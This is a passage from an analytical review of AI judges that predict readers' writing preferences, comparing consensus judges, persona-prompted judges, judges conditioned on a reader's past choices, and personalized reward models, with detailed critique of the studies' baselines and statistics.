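Somewhat newer judges have not solved the problem. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested several on a sample of 526 texts from WritingPreferenceBench. Qwen3-32B scored 63.9%, GLM-5.1 59.1% and GPT-5.2 52.7%. Giving the judges written criteria raised GPT-5.2 to 57.2% but didn't help the other two. The sample is small, with a standard error of about three points. The paper dates from June 2026, so stronger models may have done better since.

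### One judge, several majorities

In the tests by Fein, Ying and Chung and their colleagues, the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini depended heavily on which group's majority taste it had to predict.

| Test | Who chose | Texts | o4-mini's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Reddit users, through upvotes | Stories by forum users | 70.0% |
| LiteraryTaste | Three freelance readers per pair | Short human and AI texts | about 68% |
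| WritingPreferenceBench, English | Three trained annotators per pair | AI texts in eight genres | 56.6% |
| WritingPreferenceBench, Chinese | Three trained annotators per pair | AI texts in eight genres | 43.5% |

The voters, texts and prompts all differ between these tests, so the table can't show which of them matters most. The choice of texts alone can make a large difference. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports that a common method for scoring stories was 94% accurate when both stories in a pair came from AI models, but only 54% accurate when one came from a human.

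The evidence that AI judges match majority taste is therefore fairly strong for Reddit stories but weak for polished AI texts scored by trained annotators. Even within the same test, judges can match the majority in one genre and not in another.

### Why the 80% from 2023 doesn't carry over

Zheng and colleagues helped establish AI judges by reporting over 80% agreement between GPT-4 and human experts, but their test, MT-Bench, measured little taste. Its 80 questions are split evenly among eight categories. Two are writing and roleplay, and the other six include mathematics, coding and reasoning. A judge and a human with different tastes can still agree on a mathematics answer because both notice that it is wrong.

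The six models that answered the questions also differed greatly in quality. In the writing category, GPT-4 won 61% of its comparisons and LLaMA-13B, a model without chatbot training, won 15%. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with humans 70% of the time when the models were closely matched, rising to nearly 100% when they were most unequal. Comparing two competent stories is more like comparing closely matched models, so 70% is the more relevant figure.

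The 85% agreement in the first section also excludes ties. Zheng and colleagues counted a comparison as a tie when GPT-4 changed its verdict after they swapped the order of the answers. Leaving out ties reduced the number of votes on the opening questions from 1,343 to 859. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time, and humans agreed with one another 63% of the time.

### Whose majority?

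The main objection to a consensus judge is that the majority's preference depends on who votes. Suppose that 70% of one group and 40% of another prefer story A to story B. Story A wins the pooled vote only if the first group makes up more than a third of the voters, so recruiting a different mix of people could reverse the label without anyone changing their mind.

Current benchmarks can rely on very few annotators. All 1,200 English labels in WritingPreferenceBench come from a pool of four annotators, whose eight hours of training included discussing their disagreements. Such training makes the labels more consistent, but the annotators also learn a shared standard that untrained readers may not hold.

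Even a well-chosen group may have no consistent ranking. Suppose three readers rank three stories A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model gives each story one number, so it can't reproduce all three majorities. Gârbacea cites a more general result, Arrow's impossibility theorem, to argue that every way of combining preferences involves a value choice. She notes, though, that the theorem's formal conditions don't transfer directly to reward models.

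Defenders can reply that matching the taste of a known group is a legitimate goal. A magazine editor chooses stories for that magazine's readers, and few people would call this unfair to the readers of another magazine. A judge trained on r/WritingPrompts could help writers who want to do well on that forum. It is harder to justify using the same judge to train a chatbot for the general public and then describing the result simply as better writing.

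Gârbacea argues that transparent deliberation and contestable decisions could make the limits on personalization legitimate, much as legal systems set rules for people with different values. Developers could choose the voters behind a shared default in the same way. They would need to publish who voted, what question the voters answered and how the votes split on each pair, so that outsiders could see which verdicts depended on who voted.

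Openness helps people less when the group regularly outvotes them. In Gârbacea's example, 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats, so training on the pooled votes favors directness. Someone who is in the minority on formality, detail and communication style gets a model that suits them on none of the three. A shared default is easier to defend if that person can ask for something else, and a judge can only take that preference into account if someone supplies it.

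## The case for telling the judge who the reader is

A new user can usually say something about themselves before making any choices. A *persona-prompted judge* receives a description of a person along with two texts, and predicts which text that person would prefer.

### From a description to a verdict

The description of the reader, or persona, can include stated tastes, a personality profile, or demographic details such as age, education and religion. The judge reads it with the original request and the two texts, then picks the text this reader would probably like better. A researcher can check the pick only if a real person supplied the description and also chose between the same two texts.

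The main appeal is that a reader can fill in one short form instead of making dozens of comparisons. Readers can also read and correct a description of themselves, which they can't easily do with a trained model's weights.

Describing the reader to the judge can raise accuracy only by changing its verdicts. Suppose readers form two equal groups, and 70% of one group but only 40% of the other prefer story A to story B. A judge that isn't told a reader's group picks A every time and matches 55% of readers. If it is told the group, it picks A for the first and B for the second, and matches 65%. If the two shares were 60% and 52%, the judge would pick A for both groups, so telling it the group would not raise accuracy.

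### Four tests with real people

By 2024, researchers were using persona-prompted judges to evaluate personalized chatbots, often without checking the judges. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) checked four models against data from real people. They had each model rate its certainty from 1 to 100 and used 80 as the threshold for high certainty. The table shows GPT-4's results on two-way choices, where guessing gets 50%.

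| Dataset | What GPT-4 had to pick | Accuracy | High-certainty items | Accuracy on those items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | The reply a given user wrote | 94.6% | 243 of 523 | 94% |
| PRISM | The chatbot answer a given user preferred | 72.8% | 120 of 991 | 90% |
| OpinionQA | The survey answer a given person gave | 63.5% | 480 of 3,015 | 80% |
| Empathetic Conversations | The essay a given person wrote | 59.1% | 4 of 506 | 100% |

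GPT-4 averaged 72.5%, slightly ahead of Command R+ and Llama 3 70B, while GPT-3.5 averaged 63.8%. Only PRISM tests whether a model can predict which of two texts a person prefers, as a judge of writing must. Two of the other datasets test whether a model can tell who wrote a text, and OpinionQA covers opinions in a Pew survey.

The high score on Personal Reddit comes from a task close to text matching. The dataset tests whether models can infer personal details from posts, so the posts contain clues to those details. For example, someone who remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school was probably a teenager around 1990, and the description gives the author's age. Dong and colleagues compare the task to textual entailment, checking whether one text supports another, and doubt that it measures personalization. Without Personal Reddit, GPT-4's average falls to 65.1%.

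The essays in the Empathetic Conversations dataset respond to distressing news articles, which different people tend to react to in similar ways. GPT-4 did only nine points better than guessing, even though the descriptions it was given included personality scores.

The OpinionQA score lacks a useful baseline. The test used 15 two-way questions with about 200 respondents each. A judge that always gave the more popular answer would beat GPT-4 if, on average, more than about 64% of respondents chose that answer. Dong and colleagues don't report these percentages.

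### How much the description added

In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers. Dong and colleagues took 1,000 opening exchanges and removed refusals and any pair of answers the user had scored within ten points of each other. The remaining pairs were more likely to contain one clearly better answer, so a judge could do well without knowing anything about the user.

They then shortened the descriptions to three details they considered important, or to religion alone, which they considered less important. The overall accuracies below come from adding up their published counts.

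| Details in the description | PRISM, GPT-4 | PRISM, Command R+ | OpinionQA, GPT-4 | OpinionQA, Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.7% | 71.9% | 63.4% | 61.6% |
| Education, location, ethnicity | 70.6% | 67.8% | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| Religion only | 72.7% | 67.1% | 58.8% | 54.6% |

On PRISM, GPT-4 was as accurate when it knew only a user's religion as when it had the full description. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the better answer often being obvious regardless of the user, which would mean GPT-4 was mostly predicting general quality. Command R+ lost almost five points without the other details, so they may have helped it a little. On OpinionQA, both models got worse with less information, which makes sense for political and social questions.

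An appendix also reports a control with no description of the user, which scored 68.5% on PRISM, 57.5% on OpinionQA and 49.8% on Empathetic Conversations. The caption attributes these results to Command R+, but the with-description scores it lists for comparison are GPT-4's. If the control used GPT-4, the full description added 4.3 points on PRISM, but a line about religion added just as much. If it used Command R+, the full description added 3.5 points and religion alone added nothing. Either way, the judge achieved most of its full-description score without any information about the user.

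### Too little information

Dong and colleagues blame *persona sparsity*, meaning that the available description of a person often has little to do with the choice being judged. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, reveals little about which drinks they like. Even a more capable judge can't recover information that isn't in the description.

People also had trouble predicting strangers' answers. Dong and colleagues hired thirty American crowd workers to predict 300 of the OpinionQA answers from the same descriptions, with three workers on each. The workers' majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4 and 59.6% for individual workers. Dong and colleagues call humans and the model comparable in the preprint, but in the abstract they published in November 2024, they call the crowd workers "even worse" than the model. With only 300 items, GPT-4's lead of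 under three points over individual workers could easily be chance.

The certainty scores were meant to show when a description was too thin. On OpinionQA, this seems to have worked for GPT-4. It gave high certainty to 480 answers when given all the details about the person, 239 when given three, and ten when given only the person's religion.

On PRISM, the number of predictions that passed the certainty threshold fell only from 120 to 92 when the profile gave nothing but the person's religion, and 88% of those 92 were right. The instructions reserved scores above 80 for profiles with "direct and explicit evidence" of the preference. A person's religion is rarely direct evidence of which chatbot answer they prefer, so GPT-4 was probably certain because one answer was plainly better. If so, many of the pairs that pass the threshold are ones on which most readers would agree, and a personal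 judge is least needed for those.

The threshold also discards 88% of the PRISM pairs and 84% of the OpinionQA answers. A developer could leave those to a consensus judge, but would then personalize only a small share of verdicts. Weaker models' certainty was less informative. On OpinionQA, GPT-3.5 was right 56.8% of the time when it was certain and 57.8% when it wasn't. Letting the models declare a tie didn't help either, because they rarely declared one.

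### Training a model to use demographic details

A model might have to learn from data how background relates to judgment. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, who had rated short texts or conversations for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They gave one version of the model only the text, a second the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education, and a third the text and an arbitrary ID number for the rater.

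When the raters were familiar but the texts were new, the demographic details improved predictions somewhat. The ID number improved them much more, and adding the details to the ID made little difference. When the raters were new, the details and the ID each gave at most a negligible gain over the text alone. An ID can't help predict a new rater's judgments, but demographic details should if the model has learned what they imply.

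Orlikowski and colleagues then separated raters with a unique combination of details from those with a common one. Nearly all the gain came from the unique raters. If only one rater in the data is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description works like a name. The model can associate her rating habits with it without learning anything about other people with the same background.

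This undercuts the main appeal of a description, that it should work for someone the model has never seen. The study is limited because all the raters were American, most of the experiments used one small model, and nobody rated stories. But demographic details seem more likely to affect whether someone finds a comment offensive than which of two competent stories they prefer.

### When a profile points the wrong way

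A demographic profile can also make predictions worse. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) gave 23 open-weight models profiles such as "woman" or "Black woman" and asked them to rate texts from the same collection for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the five possible ratings with the distribution of ratings from real members of that group. Their similarity score is 1 when the two distributions match, and it falls as more probability has to be moved, or moved further along the scale, to make them match.

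Without a profile, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. Adding profiles helped ten of the eleven base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Among the twelve instruction-tuned models, the kind developers normally use as judges, profiles helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two.

The average for instruction-tuned models hides larger differences between groups. In offensiveness ratings, asking the models to answer as a Black rater lowered their similarity to real Black raters by 0.074, equivalent to moving 30% of the probability one step further from those raters' answers.

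The models' ratings exaggerated some differences between groups and showed others that were absent from the human ratings. Black raters scored the comments 0.052 above the overall average on a scale from 0 to 1, but their profile raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the "woman" profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. On politeness, Asian raters scored below average, but their profile raised the models' ratings.

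Some profiles improved the match for reasons that had little to do with the group. The models generally rated emails as less polite than people did, and almost any profile raised their politeness ratings. This brought them closer to human ratings in general, but only five of eleven profiles shifted ratings in the direction in which the group differed. A gain from adding a description is therefore weak evidence that a judge captures how the person described differs from other readers. The same caution applies to the four points that a line about religion may have added on PRISM.

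Occhipinti and colleagues measured groups rather than individuals, and a group's opinion of a single text often came from very few raters. They tested no models above 70 billion parameters. Among the models they tested, larger ones matched human ratings better overall but gained no more from profiles than smaller ones did.

### Descriptions written from a reader's choices

A description of someone's tastes should be more informative than their age or religion. *SenseJudge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave judges such descriptions. Three annotators each compared the same 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers in eight categories, including writing and role-play. To write the descriptions, DeepSeek-R1 read ten of each annotator's choices in each category and briefly explained each choice, for example as a preference for concise answers with a clear structure.

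Li and colleagues tried combinations of these explanations on the same ten pairs. They kept the combination whose majority vote best matched the annotator's choices and used it to judge new pairs. This raised Qwen3-14B's overall accuracy from 66.9% to 72.8% and its accuracy on writing from 61.5% to 73.7%. Three other models gained between 5 and 8 points on writing.

These gains are larger than those from demographic details in the other studies, but they may not come from learning individual tastes. All three annotators chose the same answer in 63 of the 125 writing pairs, so a judge that always sided with the majority would match each annotator 83% of the time on average, well above 73.7%. The explanations could have helped simply by showing the judge what all three annotators liked.

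Other results fit that interpretation. Qwen3-14B's largest gain, 22.9 points, was in translation, where taste seems to matter less than in fiction. Li and colleagues also selected requests on which strong models clearly outperformed weak ones, so some pairs probably differed a lot in quality. To show that the explanations were personal, they would need to give the judge one annotator's explanations and test it on another annotator's choices.

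SenseJudge also lacks the advantage of working without past choices, since each annotator must first label ten pairs per category. It is closer to showing a judge someone's past decisions, except that a language model turns them into words.

### Following a criterion and predicting a taste

A persona prompt can require a judge to follow an instruction or to predict a taste that the reader hasn't put into words. If a reader says "I don't want a story told in the present tense", the judge only has to notice the tense, but if the reader says "I like literary fiction", the judge has to guess which of two literary stories they would choose.

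Many persona prompts for fiction amount to lists of criteria. One prompt in *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) instructs the judge to read as the fiction editor of a literary magazine, who values restraint, concrete images and endings that trust the reader, and dislikes clichés and melodrama. A judge can apply these criteria well without predicting any real editor's choices.

Stated criteria seem useful when people can supply them. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that writes out a user's preferences and a scoring scheme before it scores an answer. In a preliminary experiment, a persona inferred from the user's history helped with scoring, and explicitly stated criteria made the scoring more precise.

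But people's stated tastes may not predict their choices, or AI judges may fail to use them well. In Chung and colleagues' study, models prompted with readers' survey answers did not clearly outperform the estimate for a judge given no information about the reader. A reader may value originality and still disagree with the judge about which story is original.

Tests with invented readers can't show when a person would dislike a story that matches their stated preferences. *StoryLens* (2026), which rewrites stories to suit a reader's preferences, uses five generated preference profiles in its main test set. An evaluator can check whether a rewritten chapter fits a profile, but there is no real person to ask whether they like it.

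Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, tested a tool that infers a researcher's interests from chosen papers, suggests ways to tailor a report on a question to those interests, and then writes the report. In tests with simulated users, an AI judge that saw the user's profile preferred the tailored suggestions to generic ones 91–95% of the time. In a pilot study, five real users liked both kinds at about the same rate, around 60%.

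The researchers then interviewed 21 people as they used the tool. The participants were satisfied with 73% of its profiles, suggestions and reports, but they identified nine kinds of error that the automated tests had missed. Some profiles overstated a user's expertise, for example, and some tailored suggestions strayed from the question. When AI judges predicted the participants' satisfaction ratings, they never did better than a baseline that always gave the most common answer.

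Research reports differ from stories, and 26 people are a small sample. Still, the contrast shows how a judge can be right that something matches a person's profile but wrong about whether the person wants it. Tests with real users are also uncommon. Balepur and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on personalization from a major 2025 language-processing conference, and only two had run studies with real end users.

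A better test of persona prompting on fiction would have a judge predict the same reader's choices three times: with no description, with the reader's own description, and with another reader's. If the other reader's description works just as well as the reader's own, any gain over no description comes from the prompt or from tastes the two readers share. He and colleagues ran a similar comparison for judges that see past decisions, using examples from other people as the control. The test should also score separately the pairs that a stated criterion settles, since success on those shows only that the judge can follow instructions.

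## The case for showing the judge a reader's past decisions

Readers who can't explain why they like a story can still pick it over another. An *annotator-conditioned judge* learns about a reader from such choices. Its prompt contains a few items the reader has already judged, with the reader's verdicts and sometimes their reasons, followed by a new item. The model then predicts what the reader would decide about the new item. The model stays the same, so a developer can switch to another reader by swapping the examples.

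If a reader picks a story that is shorter, darker and more personal than the alternative, that single choice doesn't show which of these qualities mattered. More examples can narrow this down, though five did little to improve Chung and colleagues' prompted models.

### Annotators who explained their choices aloud

He and colleagues tested whether richer examples help. Their system, PersonaJudge, predicts individual annotators' judgments of chatbot answers. They recruited 32 professional annotators to compare pairs of answers for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. For each of these two tasks, 21 annotators made 100 judgments each, for a total of 4,200 across both tasks. They could prefer either answer or choose "neutral".

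The software recorded clicks, scrolling and mouse movements. Annotators later watched a replay of their session and explained each decision aloud. An example in the prompt could contain the choice alone, or the choice with the click data, the spoken reasons or both.

In PersonaJudge, the model first predicts whether a person would have any preference and, if so, then predicts which answer they would prefer. He and colleagues tested each of the four kinds of example in sets of one, two, four and eight with four models, for 64 conditions in total. They drew the examples from 40 of each annotator's judgments and tested on the other 60. The base judge answered the same questions without examples.

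| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess among three answers | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Base judge, no examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Choices only | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Choices and click data | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Choices, click data and spoken reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |
| Choices and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| The person's most common answer every time | 49.9% | 46.8% |

The rows with examples average over all models and numbers of examples, and the last row comes from differences that He and colleagues report. Spoken reasons raised accuracy on both tasks, though the gain over choices alone was statistically significant only for helpfulness. Click data lowered accuracy, and the drop was significant for harmlessness. The prompts contained raw event logs, and He and colleagues suggest simpler summaries, such as the time spent on each answer, might work better.

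The best overall setup gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight past choices and the spoken reasons for them. It scored 58.1% on harmlessness, 9.9 points above the same model without examples, and 55.8% on helpfulness, a gain of 5.8 points. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because He and colleagues used the same test items to pick this setup from 64. After correction for the number of comparisons, only three of the 64 setups showed a significant gain on harmlessness, and none did on helpfulness.

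The reasons also take a long time to write. Annotators took just under a minute to make a choice and about five more to explain it. Eight explained choices take a reader about 45 minutes, enough time to make around 50 choices without explanations. Accuracy levelled off after four examples, but nobody tested prompts with 50.

### Someone else's examples

Examples could help just by showing the model how people in general do the task. To check this, He and colleagues scored predictions made from other annotators' examples against the target annotator's choices. The target annotator's own examples did better, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, which is the study's best evidence that the judge learned something specific to that person.

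On harmlessness, the advantage was absent with one example and grew to about four points with four or eight, as one would expect if the model was gradually learning about the person. On helpfulness, the advantage was already four points with one example and hardly changed with more. Part of the helpfulness advantage may come from a special rule for two annotators who rarely chose "neutral". He and colleagues skipped the first step for them and never predicted that answer. This rule relies on knowing the annotators' habits, whatever the examples contain.

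### Learning when to say "neutral"

Much of the average improvement over the base judge seems to come from predicting "neutral" more often. Annotators gave that answer 44% of the time on harmlessness and 31% on helpfulness, while the base judge gave it less than 2% of the time on both. With examples, the models gave it about 15% of the time on harmlessness and 12% on helpfulness.

The examples don't seem to have improved predictions of which answer a person preferred. The published rates imply that when an annotator had a preference, the base judge picked the preferred answer about 79% of the time on harmlessness and 71% on helpfulness, compared with 58% and 63% for PersonaJudge. PersonaJudge sometimes returned "neutral" in these cases, but even when it picked an answer, it was right only 72% and 70% of the time. These are averages over all 64 conditions, so the best setup may have done better.

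Two of the 21 annotators also accounted for the entire average gain on harmlessness. Averaged over models and conditions, accuracy rose from 12% to 53% for one and from 21% to 45% for the other. It fell slightly on average for the remaining 19. The first annotator must have chosen "neutral" very often, since a judge that almost never gives that answer was nearly always wrong about them.

People differ consistently in how readily they call two answers equal. Among the ten annotators who did both tasks, those who often chose "neutral" on one tended to do so on the other, with a correlation of 0.73. But knowing this about a reader is of little use to a judge that has to pick one of two stories.

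### What a gain over a baseline means

For the annotator whose accuracy rose from 12% to 53%, answering "neutral" every time would probably have scored higher than PersonaJudge. This is the *per-person majority baseline*, which always predicts a person's most common answer without reading the item. A judge can beat random guessing, and even a judge without examples, just by learning what that answer is. The judge has to beat the baseline to show that it has learned how the person responds to particular texts.

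Averaged over all conditions, PersonaJudge scored 1.9 points below this baseline on harmlessness and 4.2 points above it on helpfulness. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a conference poster, He and colleagues conclude that the method complements consensus judges but doesn't replace them.

That average includes the conditions with click data, which lowered accuracy. The best setup scored eight points above the baseline on harmlessness and nine on helpfulness, but those figures have the selection problem described above. On helpfulness, even the base judge scored about three points above the baseline with no information about the person. A judge can beat a person's habit by recognizing good answers, so its score is evidence of personal taste only if it beats both the habit and a judge that reads the texts with no information about the reader.

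He and colleagues also looked at cases where an annotator disagreed with the majority of the three people who had judged the pair, which were 20% of judgments on harmlessness and 23% on helpfulness. PersonaJudge predicted the annotator's answer in 37% of these cases for harmlessness and 36% for helpfulness. A judge that always predicted the majority's answer would get none of them right, so He and colleagues argue that the correct predictions must come from information about the individual.

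However, a random guess among three answers would be right 33% of the time. The published rates also imply that PersonaJudge's predictions differed from the majority answer about half the time, so it was bound to match some dissenters by accident.

The judge did depart from the majority 12–15 points more often when the annotator had done so too. This could mean that it had learned something about the annotator's taste, but ambiguous pairs would produce the same pattern, since both people and models are more likely to stray from the majority on them. When the annotator and the judge both departed, they gave the same answer 62–63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This could also happen without any knowledge of the annotator. If two people call a pair equal and a third slightly prefers the better answer, a judge that notices which answer is better will side with the third.

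Repeating these counts with another person's examples would distinguish between the two explanations. Without that check, the 36% adds little to the evidence from the overall comparison, where using a person's own examples gave a gain of three or four points.

### Business ideas and strict experts

Some people also score everything lower than others do, and a judge can learn this habit without learning their taste. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) collected 3,109 expert scores for 307 product ideas, which AI systems had generated from patents in language processing, computer science and materials chemistry. Experts scored the ideas against six criteria on four- or five-level scales.

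The experts' agreement on exact scores was often no better than chance, even with written descriptions of each level. Their average scores also differed widely, especially on how much customers need a product and how large its market is.

Hirota and colleagues compared a zero-shot judge, which received only the scoring instructions, with judges that also received up to nine scored examples. The pooled-history judge received scores from several other experts, and the own-history judge received scores from the expert it had to predict. No example came from the same patent as the idea being judged. Across four Qwen3 models, the own-history judge usually agreed most with the expert, followed by the pooled-history judge.

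In the table, Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on exact scores and is given for GPT-5 mini. The overlap is the share of ideas in an expert's top half that the judge also put in its own top half when its prompt included nine examples.

| Criterion | Alpha, pooled history | Alpha, own history | Overlap, pooled history | Overlap, own history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | −0.08 | 0.08 | 59% | 64% |
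| Technical validity | −0.04 | −0.01 | 46% | 62% |
| Innovativeness | 0.24 | 0.23 | 68% | 56% |
| Competitive advantage | −0.03 | −0.12 | 66% | 64% |
| Customer need | 0.19 | 0.40 | 61% | 62% |
| Market size | 0.05 | 0.26 | 49% | 67% |

Alpha is very sensitive to differences in how strictly the judge and the expert score. Suppose an expert scores half the ideas 2 and the other half 3, while a judge gives the same ideas 3 and 4. The judge ranks the ideas exactly as the expert does, yet its alpha is 0. Showing the judge a few of the expert's scores could correct the one-point difference and raise alpha to 1, without teaching it anything about which ideas the expert prefers.

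The paper gives an example of such a correction. An expert gave an idea for customizing medical-records software 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. The own-history judge also gave it a 2, while the pooled-history judge gave it a 4. Hirota and colleagues note that both judges described the idea in similar terms but applied different thresholds.

The overlap measure removes most of this effect because it compares each expert's ranking with the judge's. Using the expert's own history raises the average overlap across the six criteria from 58% to 62%. For customer need, alpha doubles but the overlap barely changes, which suggests the judge mainly learned how strict the expert was. For technical validity and market size, the overlap rises by 17–18 points, so strictness can't easily explain those gains. These comparisons are rough because the two measures may come from different models, and scales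 this short produce many ties.

The expert's own past decisions didn't help on innovativeness, probably the criterion closest to literary taste, where the overlap fell by 12 points. Experts agreed on innovativeness more than on most other criteria, so examples from several people may have given the judge a better sense of their shared standard.

Hirota and colleagues don't report how well a judge would do by always predicting an expert's usual score, and they didn't run a control with examples from a single different expert. The pooled-history prompt mixed examples from strict and generous experts, and this inconsistency may have made the model's predictions worse. Part of the own-history judge's advantage may therefore come from seeing consistent examples, whoever supplied them.

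### Discarding uncertain predictions

Discarding a judge's least certain predictions can make its accuracy look better, since those predictions are often for the hard items. Hirota and colleagues asked their judges for a confidence score from 0 to 100 and dropped every prediction below 80. This removed less than 0.32% of predictions for every criterion and field, whereas the same threshold discarded 88% of the chatbot pairs in Dong and colleagues' test.

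The filter therefore had almost no effect on the figures. But the judges reported high confidence even on criteria where they agreed with experts no better than chance, so a developer could not have used these scores to decide when to ask the expert instead.

### A creativity judge trained on surprise

An expert's reasons can also help train a judge. Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, used 48 stories from an existing test of creative writing. Three experts had answered yes-or-no questions about each story and explained their answers. They used five of the questions, such as whether the story is original and free of clichés, for a total of 720 verdicts.

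In this method, a first model scores each story twice, once with the expert's explanation and once with only a code identifying the expert. The difference measures how much the explanation changes the model's opinion:

curiosity score = score with the explanation − score with the expert's code

Training brings the two scores closer together and teaches the model to recognize which expert wrote an explanation. A second model then predicts the expert's verdict from the story, the question and the curiosity score.

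Curiosity-driven judges built on four Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters had kappas of 0.36–0.43 with the experts' verdicts. The same models scored 0.11–0.17 after ordinary training to write an expert's explanation and verdict. GPT-5's predictions, made after seeing one example from the same expert, had a correlation of 0.24 with the verdicts, compared with 0.52–0.61 for the curiosity-driven judges.

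These gains may not reflect personal taste. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues pool their main results over all experts, so the gain for any one person is unknown. They trained the judge on who wrote each explanation to personalize its judgments, but found that removing this training made no difference with the human experts.

A more serious problem is that the curiosity score requires the expert's explanation of their verdict on the story being judged. An explanation such as "the plot is full of clichés" reveals the verdict. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues don't say where the explanation comes from when the judge predicts a new verdict. If they used the expert's real explanation, the test measured how well a model can infer a verdict from the expert's reasons for it.

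One result fits the possibility that the explanations reveal the verdict. When the judges were trained on four questions and tested on the fifth, their kappa rose to 0.40–0.51. Models usually do worse on a question they haven't trained on, and on average the ordinary models did. But an explanation would reveal the verdict on any question, including one the judge hadn't trained on.

The gains also look smaller against a simple baseline. The published precision, recall and kappa imply that about 30% of the experts' answers were "yes", so always answering "no" would be right about 70% of the time. The curiosity-driven judges were right 68–72% of the time. Their kappas show that they could partly separate the "yes" stories from the others, but they answered "yes" too often to gain much accuracy.

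The gains look larger in the paper's F1 score, which combines precision and recall for "yes" answers. The curiosity-driven judges scored 0.60–0.64 and GPT-5 scored 0.35. A judge that said "yes" to every story would score about 0.47, well above GPT-5.

### Predicting what users of a research tool would like

Balepur and colleagues tested whether AI judges could predict users' satisfaction with a research tool, and a constant answer was hard to beat there too. The test drew on 1,044 judgments from the interviews with users. For each of the nine common kinds of error, the researchers matched every output a user had disliked because of that error with two outputs the same user had liked, one chosen at random and the other chosen as the closest in style to the disliked output.

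A judge that always predicted "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. Four AI judges received the same context as the users, including the papers the users had chosen, plus a definition of the error and six labeled examples. None did significantly better than always predicting "liked" on any kind of error, and using fewer examples or removing the definitions didn't help.

The tests were small, though. The error counts imply about 54 to 129 outputs for each kind of error. With 54 outputs, a judge would need to be right a little over 80% of the time to pass a significance test corrected for comparing four judges. The study therefore shows that the judges weren't good at this task, but it could have missed a weak ability. Balepur and colleagues suggest that reward models trained on more data from real users might do better.

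### A baseline for choices between stories

The per-person majority baseline is much weaker when readers choose between two stories. If researchers shuffle which story appears as A, a reader's most common answer is right only about half the time, so almost any judge can beat it. A reader's strictness also doesn't affect the choice, because someone who scores both stories a point lower still prefers the same one.

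Readers can have simple habits that predict their choices, such as nearly always picking the shorter story. Researchers can find the single rule that best fits a reader's earlier choices and apply it to new pairs of stories. If a judge sees those earlier choices but predicts new ones no better than the rule does, it may have learned nothing more than the rule, even if it explains its verdicts in terms of voice and character.

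## The case for a reward model for each reader

To train a writing model for one reader, a developer needs a score for every draft the model produces. An ordinary reward model gives a draft the same score for every reader, but a *personalized reward model* can score the same draft high for one reader and low for another.

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) define the task formally in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. Each user u has a hidden reward function R_u. When the user picks A over B, researchers learn only that R_u(A) is greater than R_u(B). A system has to estimate R_u from a few such choices, often 5 to 15, well enough to predict the user's other choices.

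### Three ways to make the score depend on the reader

Chung and colleagues trained a complete model on each reader's choices, but they picked the best results on the test pairs, so the models' real accuracy is unclear. Other designs share nearly all of the model across readers and fit only a small part to each reader.

The simplest personal part is a list of weights. A shared system scores each text on K qualities, such as humor or clarity, and the reader's score is a weighted sum:

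r_u(text) = w₁·q₁(text) + w₂·q₂(text) + … + w_K·q_K(text)

Suppose story A is one point ahead of story B in vividness and one point behind in clarity. A reader who gives vividness a weight of 2 and clarity a weight of 1 scores A one point higher overall, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that this reader will choose A 73% of the time. For a reader with the opposite weights, it predicts 27%.

This design can't represent a taste for anything the qualities don't measure. *The Missing Coefficients* fixes the qualities in advance, but it cites two systems, PReF and LoRe, that learn them from many users' choices. These systems then need to learn only a set of weights for each new user.

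In the second design, a vector z_u, a list of numbers with no preset meaning, represents the reader:

r_u(text) = f(text, z_u)

This approach goes back to variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024. One network, the encoder, takes some of a reader's past choices and produces a range of plausible vectors for that reader. A second network, f, uses a vector from that range to score a text. Developers train both networks together to predict the choices of many readers. A penalty keeps the vectors close to a common starting distribution, which limits how much a few choices can shift them. A related method, PAL, represents each reader as a mixture of a few typical tastes.

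The third design replaces the vector with a written profile:

r_u(text) = f(text, profile_u)

The profile resembles the descriptions in persona prompting, except that a model infers it from the reader's choices. A developer can give the same profile to a different model.

### How SynthesizeMe writes a profile

Ryan and colleagues' method, SynthesizeMe, builds a profile in three steps. It has to deal with what they call *preference attribution*, the problem that a choice shows what someone preferred but not why.

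In the first step, a language model receives a user's request and two answers, with no information about the user. It reasons about which answer the user might prefer, then predicts the choice. SynthesizeMe discards the explanation if the prediction is wrong. It does this for ten random subsets of the user's choices, producing ten sets of explanations. It then puts each set into a judge's prompt as examples, tests the judge on the user's other choices, and keeps the set that works best.

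In the second step, a language model turns the surviving explanations and choices into a profile. Ryan and colleagues used an automatic optimizer to improve the instructions for this step.

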